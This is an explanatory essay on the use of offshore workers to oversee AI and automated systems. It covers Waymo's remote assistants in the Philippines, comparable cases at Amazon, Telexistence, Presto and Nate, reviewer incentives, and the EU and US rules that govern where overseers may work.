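Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the people who help its cars work overseas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called this "a safety issue" (SFist, *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). Peña answered that the assistants give guidance and never drive. Markey had written to seven driverless-vehicle companies the day before the hearing. His office has posted their replies together, starting with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora. Waymo's reply came from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations.

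McNamara wrote that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly half in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two Philippine cities. Waymo's fleet then had just over 3,000 cars in six American cities. It had spread to 15 cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The number of assistants has probably changed since McNamara wrote.

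The assistants answer questions from the cars' software and don't watch the cars. When the software is unsure about something, it sends a request to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. An answer arrives within seconds, but the software has usually resolved the question by then, and it can reject the answer.

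Waymo's 70 assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The company provides about 400,000 paid trips a week, so the average trip can use at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. The cars drive about ten miles per trip, including the miles without passengers, which might take a human driver half an hour. The review share is therefore at most about 6 percent, and lower if the assistants spend part of their shifts waiting.

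A team of senior assistants in the United States handles the hardest cases, which involve collisions, the police and towing. They also have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo had used it only in training. This resembles Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, in which people in the poorer country handle routine questions and people in the richer one handle exceptions.

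Waymo hasn't disclosed what it pays, but it probably saves little by staffing these posts abroad. Keeping 35 posts filled all year takes about 307,000 hours. At the earlier estimates of $28 an hour for an American customer service worker and $14 for a Philippine contractor's billing rate, moving them abroad would save about $4.3 million a year, or 21 cents a trip, which is too little to decide whether a robotaxi service makes money. Waymo also gets daytime and evening staff for the American night, since 2 a.m. in San Francisco is early evening in Manila, and a backup if another centre fails.

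### Delay and driving licences

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026) compared the seven companies and found that only Waymo had assistants overseas. It criticised the longer delay, the assistants' lack of American driving licences, and the chance that foreign rather than American law would govern data security.

The table gives the companies' figures for how long a message takes to travel one way between a car and an assistant. It leaves out the time the assistant needs to think.

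| Company | Where assistants work | Typical one-way delay | Worst case given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | United States | 150 milliseconds | none |
| Waymo | Philippines | 250 milliseconds | none |
| May Mobility | United States | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | none |
| Motional | United States | 300 milliseconds from car to assistant, 80 back | none |
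| Zoox | United States | none | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | United States | none | none |

Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. McNamara argues that Waymo's assistants don't drive. A question and its answer take about 200 milliseconds longer to travel to and from the Philippines than to and from an American centre. In that time a car at 30 miles an hour travels about nine feet. This matters a lot to someone steering, but little to someone who takes several seconds to say whether a road is closed while the software keeps control of the car.

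McNamara also argues that network quality matters more than distance, and that Waymo's two American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that, by Waymo's own figures, the delay is two-thirds longer overseas than in the United States. Both are right, but Motional's American staff receive information from the car more slowly than Waymo's Philippine staff do, so keeping the work in the United States doesn't guarantee a shorter delay.

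The criticism about licences is stronger. Waymo's Philippine assistants need a Philippine driving licence, five years of clean driving records, fairly fluent English and training in American road rules, but they have not passed an American driving test. An American licence would not guarantee that they knew the local rules either, since road rules differ between states and an assistant licensed in Michigan may advise a car in Texas. A test on the rules of each city where the cars run would check the relevant knowledge more directly, wherever the assistant lives.

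The other six companies' use of domestic assistants is only weak evidence that offshore assistance is unsafe, because some of them would gain little by moving the work abroad. May Mobility has a small team in one Michigan office, and opening a second office in Manila would cost more than it saved. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, so delay matters more for Tesla. Aurora's assistants are employees who can receive bonuses and shares, while Waymo supervises its Philippine staff through contractors.

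### A wrong answer about a school bus

In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. The car's software prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past without crashing while the stop arms were still out.

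The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, so the mistake is no evidence against overseas staff. Markey's office used the incident to question whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an out-of-date picture. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

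The incident weakens the companies' claim that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer when it requested help with something it could not determine. The assistant's accuracy matters most in these cases, because the car's ability to reject bad advice offers the least protection.

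Assistants weren't the main problem with school buses, either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars to fix software that could make them pass stopped buses. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began reviewing whether the fix had worked in 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). When the NTSB opened its own investigation, Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

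In a second investigation, the NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a schoolchild in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This single case fits McNamara's statement that only American staff handle collisions.

### Shop cameras, robots and drive-through orders

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers leave a shop without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. The technology news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system and that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50 or fewer. The story spread widely in 2024, and Amazon called it inaccurate. It said the staff mainly labelled video to improve the software and checked only a small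 minority of purchases, from recordings, when the software's confidence was low.

The dispute is about what share of sales the workers in India reviewed. If they checked 70 percent, they were doing much of a cashier's job, whereas checking a few percent would make them more like the analysts who sample calls in a call centre. Amazon hasn't published a rate that would settle the question. Either way, the reviewers work after the customer has left, so a delay of minutes or even hours does little more than make the receipt late.

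Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores, uses staff in Manila to monitor the robots and take control when they fail. Rest of World reported in 2025 that about 60 people in a Manila office monitored robots in more than 300 stores, each responsible for about 50 robots. The robots failed about 4 percent of the time, for example by dropping a can. A worker then put on a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot's arm directly, which could take up to five minutes. This gave the worker full control from another country, but a mistake usually led to nothing worse than a spilled drink. Workers earned $250 to $315 a month, or roughly $1.40 to $1.80 an hour, about a fifth of Tokyo's minimum wage.

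Presto Automation sold an AI system that took orders at American drive-through restaurants. Bloomberg reported in December 2023, based on the company's filings, that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 percent of orders. The workers had to respond while the customer waited in the car. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its system removed the need for people to take orders.

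Nate, an American start-up, offered an app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, much as an AI agent would. US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud in April 2025, alleging that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the checkout pages by hand and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero.

| System | Overseas staff | Who decides | Time available | Reported pay |
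|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Philippines | The car's software, after advice | Seconds | none |
| Amazon's Just Walk Out | India | Software, with people checking uncertain sales | After the customer leaves | none |
| Telexistence robots | Manila | The robot until it fails, then the worker | Up to five minutes | $250 to $315 a month |
| Presto drive-through orders | Philippines and elsewhere | Software, with people correcting orders | While the customer waits | none |
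| Nate's shopping app | Philippines | The worker, according to prosecutors | After the customer orders | none |

Most of these cases became public through a Senate hearing, a leak, a company filing or a prosecution. Companies whose offshore staff work well have little reason to announce it, so the known cases probably involve more problems than the unknown ones. The known cases also show that companies can describe work as "oversight" when people are doing the task themselves. If people review more than half of a system's output, the firm has offshored the job more than it has automated it.

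### What distance and low pay could do to oversight

Local knowledge is the most obvious difficulty. The stop arm on a school bus is largely a North American device, so a remote driver in Manila would know it only from training. A refund reviewer faces the same problem with consumer law or with what counts as normal wear on winter boots. Training can fill these known gaps, but it is harder to prepare someone for situations that neither the trainer nor the trainee thought of, and agents tend to pass those situations to supervisors.

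Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, and a contractor that earns a fixed fee per case makes more money when its staff decide faster. In a 2009 experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that paying workers more led them to do more tasks but not to do them better. Paying for a completed batch produced better work for less money than paying for each item. In a 2015 experiment on the same platform, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for accuracy improved work such as proofreading, where extra effort helps. The way a firm pays its reviewers could therefore matter more than the amount.

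A 2015 study by Leib Litman and colleagues found that pay affected the quality of Indian workers' answers on Mechanical Turk, but not that of American workers' answers. This is the most direct evidence that low pay could harm oversight in a low-wage country. But the workers were anonymous people answering surveys for small sums, without the training, certificates or supervisors that Waymo's assistants have.

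Low wages can also improve oversight if the firm spends some of the savings on more review. A five-minute check costs about $2.33 at the American loaded wage and 45 cents at the Philippine one. If the American reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and each Philippine reviewer misses 20 percent, two Philippine reviewers working separately would both miss only 4 percent, for 89 cents, provided their mistakes are unrelated. They would miss more if they had the same training and looked at the same misleading screen. Still, a firm that pays less for reviewers can afford a second opinion or more time for each case, though a contractor bidding against rivals may choose not to pay for either.

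Reviewers in any country struggle when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for target objects missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained a target, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. As agents improve, reviewing their work becomes more like searching for the rare targets. Long shifts and night work could make reviewers miss more. Airport security services address the same problem by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray screens, and a firm could similarly insert known mistakes among the refunds an agent processes.

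High staff turnover means that more reviewers are still learning to recognise an agent's mistakes. If a third of a centre's staff leave each year and the centre replaces them steadily, about one in six of the people on duty has been there less than six months. Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months and removes them from live work after a mistake, which limits the problem but adds to the cost.

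Whether reviewers work for a contractor could matter more than how far away they are. A reviewer who stops an agent interrupts the client's business. The contractor depends on that client for revenue, so its managers have a reason to keep such interruptions rare, even if nobody says so. The evidence for this is indirect. Sama lost its contract with Meta soon after some of its labellers spoke to journalists about footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputed. Some oversight jobs include explicit power to stop the system. Bot Auto, a driverless-truck company in Houston, lets its remote assistants shut down a truck at a police officer's request. In August 2026 it promised to keep them all in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*, and said this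 would prevent delay and miscommunication in an emergency.

The best-documented harm from offshore support staff is data theft. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customers' details, and estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. A bribe that would tempt few people in San Francisco could be worth months of pay in a lower-wage country. People who review an AI agent's decisions would often see the same records. But domestic staff sell data too, and a company can limit how many records each worker can open, wherever they are.

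### Evidence that distance need not hurt

Some of the best evidence that distance does little harm comes from software. In a 2009 study of Windows Vista, Christian Bird and colleagues compared components written by engineers in one place with those written by engineers in several places, sometimes on different continents. After accounting for team size, they found that both kinds had about the same number of failures after release. The engineers were all Microsoft employees with the same tools and managers, so the study separates the effect of distance from the effects of outsourcing and very low pay.

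The same separation exists in radiology. From the early 2000s, American hospitals sent night-time scans to radiologists in places such as Sydney, where it was daytime. Many of these radiologists had trained in America, held American licences and earned American-level pay. Hospitals accepted that a well-rested specialist abroad could read a scan as well as a tired one nearby. Waymo uses Philippine staff during the American night partly for the same reason, but they do not have American licences or American pay.

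Results from customer service are less favourable. Jonathan Whitaker and colleagues found that American firms that moved customer service offshore had lower customer satisfaction. But satisfaction includes how customers feel about an accent or a poor phone line, neither of which affects a supervisor who reads a transcript and approves a refund. By contrast, American Express's card operation in India reportedly outdid the company's offices in richer countries, but that judgement came from Raman Roy, who set up its Indian centre.

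None of these studies measures how often people in two countries catch the same AI system's mistakes, which is the data needed to settle the question. Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car and samples them for quality, so it could compare error rates in Michigan and the Philippines for the same type of question, but it hasn't published such a comparison. An independent audit in 2025 by the German certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's training and practices met an industry guideline, but this doesn't give an error rate. All seven companies also refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step in.

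### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on who may oversee an AI system. These rules apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires a design that lets those people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, two qualified people must confirm the match separately.

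These articles don't specify where the overseer must be. A bank in Frankfurt could use reviewers in Manila if they were trained and could overrule the system. Moving the work abroad doesn't avoid the duty, because the law also covers firms outside the EU when people inside it use the system's output. The hardest requirement for an offshore contractor to meet is having the authority to overrule the system. A reviewer who may only flag a decision for someone in Frankfurt to reconsider probably lacks that authority, so the bank would need a second person who has it.

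The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. These duties don't cover the refund agent. An online shop must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act doesn't require the shop to have anyone check the refunds.

For the firms it covers, the Act mainly affects the review share and the set-up cost. Training reviewers and giving them time to question decisions costs less where wages are low. If the rule raised the review share from 0.2 to 0.4 in the earlier one-hour example, it would add $8 to the cost with an American reviewer and $2.40 with an Indian one. A law that requires more careful oversight without specifying where it happens therefore makes offshore reviewers more attractive.

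### American proposals on location

The United States has no general rule on where an AI system's overseers may live. Florida was the only state that required remote operators of driverless vehicles to be in the country, according to Markey's February letter to the companies. Rules written for remote drivers might not cover people who only advise, so Waymo has a legal as well as a technical reason to insist on the distinction between advising and driving.

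The most advanced federal proposal, part of the $580 billion BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill, would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers for driverless commercial vehicles to be in the United States. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, although their title suggests a vote of the full House. The wording quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) includes American territories, so a company could put its assistants in Puerto Rico or Guam, where pay is lower than on the mainland.

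The bill would not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, because it covers heavy vehicles, large passenger vehicles and those carrying hazardous materials, and leaves out most robotaxis, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Aurora and Bot Auto already keep their assistants in the United States, so the rule would mainly stop truck companies from moving the work abroad later. Other requirements could cost these companies more. Assistants would need a commercial driving licence, and time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time, which federal rules limit to 11 hours in a shift. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, though with breaks. A new committee would also advise on how many trucks one person may look after, and that limit would directly set the minimum review share.

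Congress had not passed the bill by late November. The existing transport law was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended it to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The Senate had not published a full bill of its own when it proposed that extension (Roads & Bridges, *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension as Congress Buys More Time*). On 19 November, a Utah congressman and local business leaders were still urging Congress to pass the House version (South Valley Ledger, 2026, *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11*).

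Robotaxis could face separate rules. When the report came out in March, Markey's office promised a bill on where assistants work, how long messages take, what qualifications assistants need and what companies must report. It also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. Donnelly's blog post *Remote assistance operators* describes proposed legislation that would also limit the number of cars per assistant and require a local driving licence, but doesn't name the bill. Concern about overseas staff is bipartisan. In February the Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026), a Republican from Georgia, asked the transport secretary to investigate foreign-based assistants.

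Two other bills would affect office work. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require call-centre staff to say where they are and to transfer a caller to someone in the United States on request. It would also require companies to disclose their use of AI. The HIRE Act, which Senator Bernie Moreno introduced that September, would put a 25 percent tax on payments to foreign workers or firms for services to American consumers, and would stop companies from deducting those payments from their taxable profits.

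### How the rules change the cheapest choice

The earlier example shows that these rules could push firms in opposite directions. In that example, an American firm had a one-hour task, an agent that cost $7 including set-up, and a review share of 0.2. The table assumes that the HIRE Act's tax would apply to the firm's full $12 hourly cost of Indian labour, and leaves out the lost tax deduction.

| Rule | Indian worker | Agent with Indian reviewer | Agent with US reviewer | Cheapest choice |
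|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | $9.40 | $15 | Agent with Indian reviewer |
| 25 percent tax on payments abroad | $15 | $10 | $15 | Agent with Indian reviewer |
| Reviewers must be in the US | $12 | not allowed | $15 | Indian worker |
| All staff must be in the US | not allowed | not allowed | $15 | Agent with US reviewer |

The tax adds $3 to the cost of the Indian worker but only 60 cents to the cost of the agent, because the agent needs a fifth as much labour. A tax meant to protect American clerks would therefore encourage firms to replace Indian clerks with agents. If the rule requires only reviewers to be in the United States, the firm goes back to sending the whole job to India. That is unlikely for trucks, because the driving can't be done from India, but it could happen with office work. If all the staff must be in the United States, an American worker costs $40 and the firm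 chooses the agent. Such a rule would bring a little oversight work back to the United States, but most of the clerks' jobs would go to software.

A disclosure rule raises the cost of offshore calls by an amount that depends on how many customers ask for an American. At loaded wages, a ten-minute call costs 89 cents in Manila and about $4.67 in Ohio. If three callers in ten asked for an American, the average cost would rise to about $2. The offshore part of the rule would not apply to an AI agent whose work a reviewer in Manila checks in the background, since the customer never speaks to the reviewer. The company would still have to disclose the AI, and some customers would ask for a person.

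### Where the data may go

Data protection rules can restrict offshore oversight of AI agents without mentioning it. When a reviewer in Manila who works for a separate company opens a customer's file on a German server, European regulators treat this as a transfer of personal data abroad, even if the file never leaves the server. The EU allows unrestricted transfers to countries whose privacy laws it has recognised as adequate, but India and the Philippines are not among them. A firm must therefore sign standard contract terms with its contractor there and assess whether local law undermines them. This is mostly a fixed cost, so a small shop pays more per case than a large bank with millions of cases.

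American rules are narrower. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted access by China, Russia and a few other countries to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The rule would keep a firm from sending certain review work to China, but it doesn't cover India or the Philippines. Firms can also limit what reviewers see, for example by hiding names and card numbers, though reviewers sometimes need those details to spot a mistake.

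Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for older people, doesn't pay for services performed outside the United States. Hospitals that sent night scans abroad therefore used the overseas reading for urgent decisions and had a radiologist in the United States produce the final reading in the morning. They paid for two readings but avoided employing a specialist overnight. An American firm under a similar rule could have a reviewer in Manila check every decision its AI agent makes and pay someone in Ohio to approve the most important ones.
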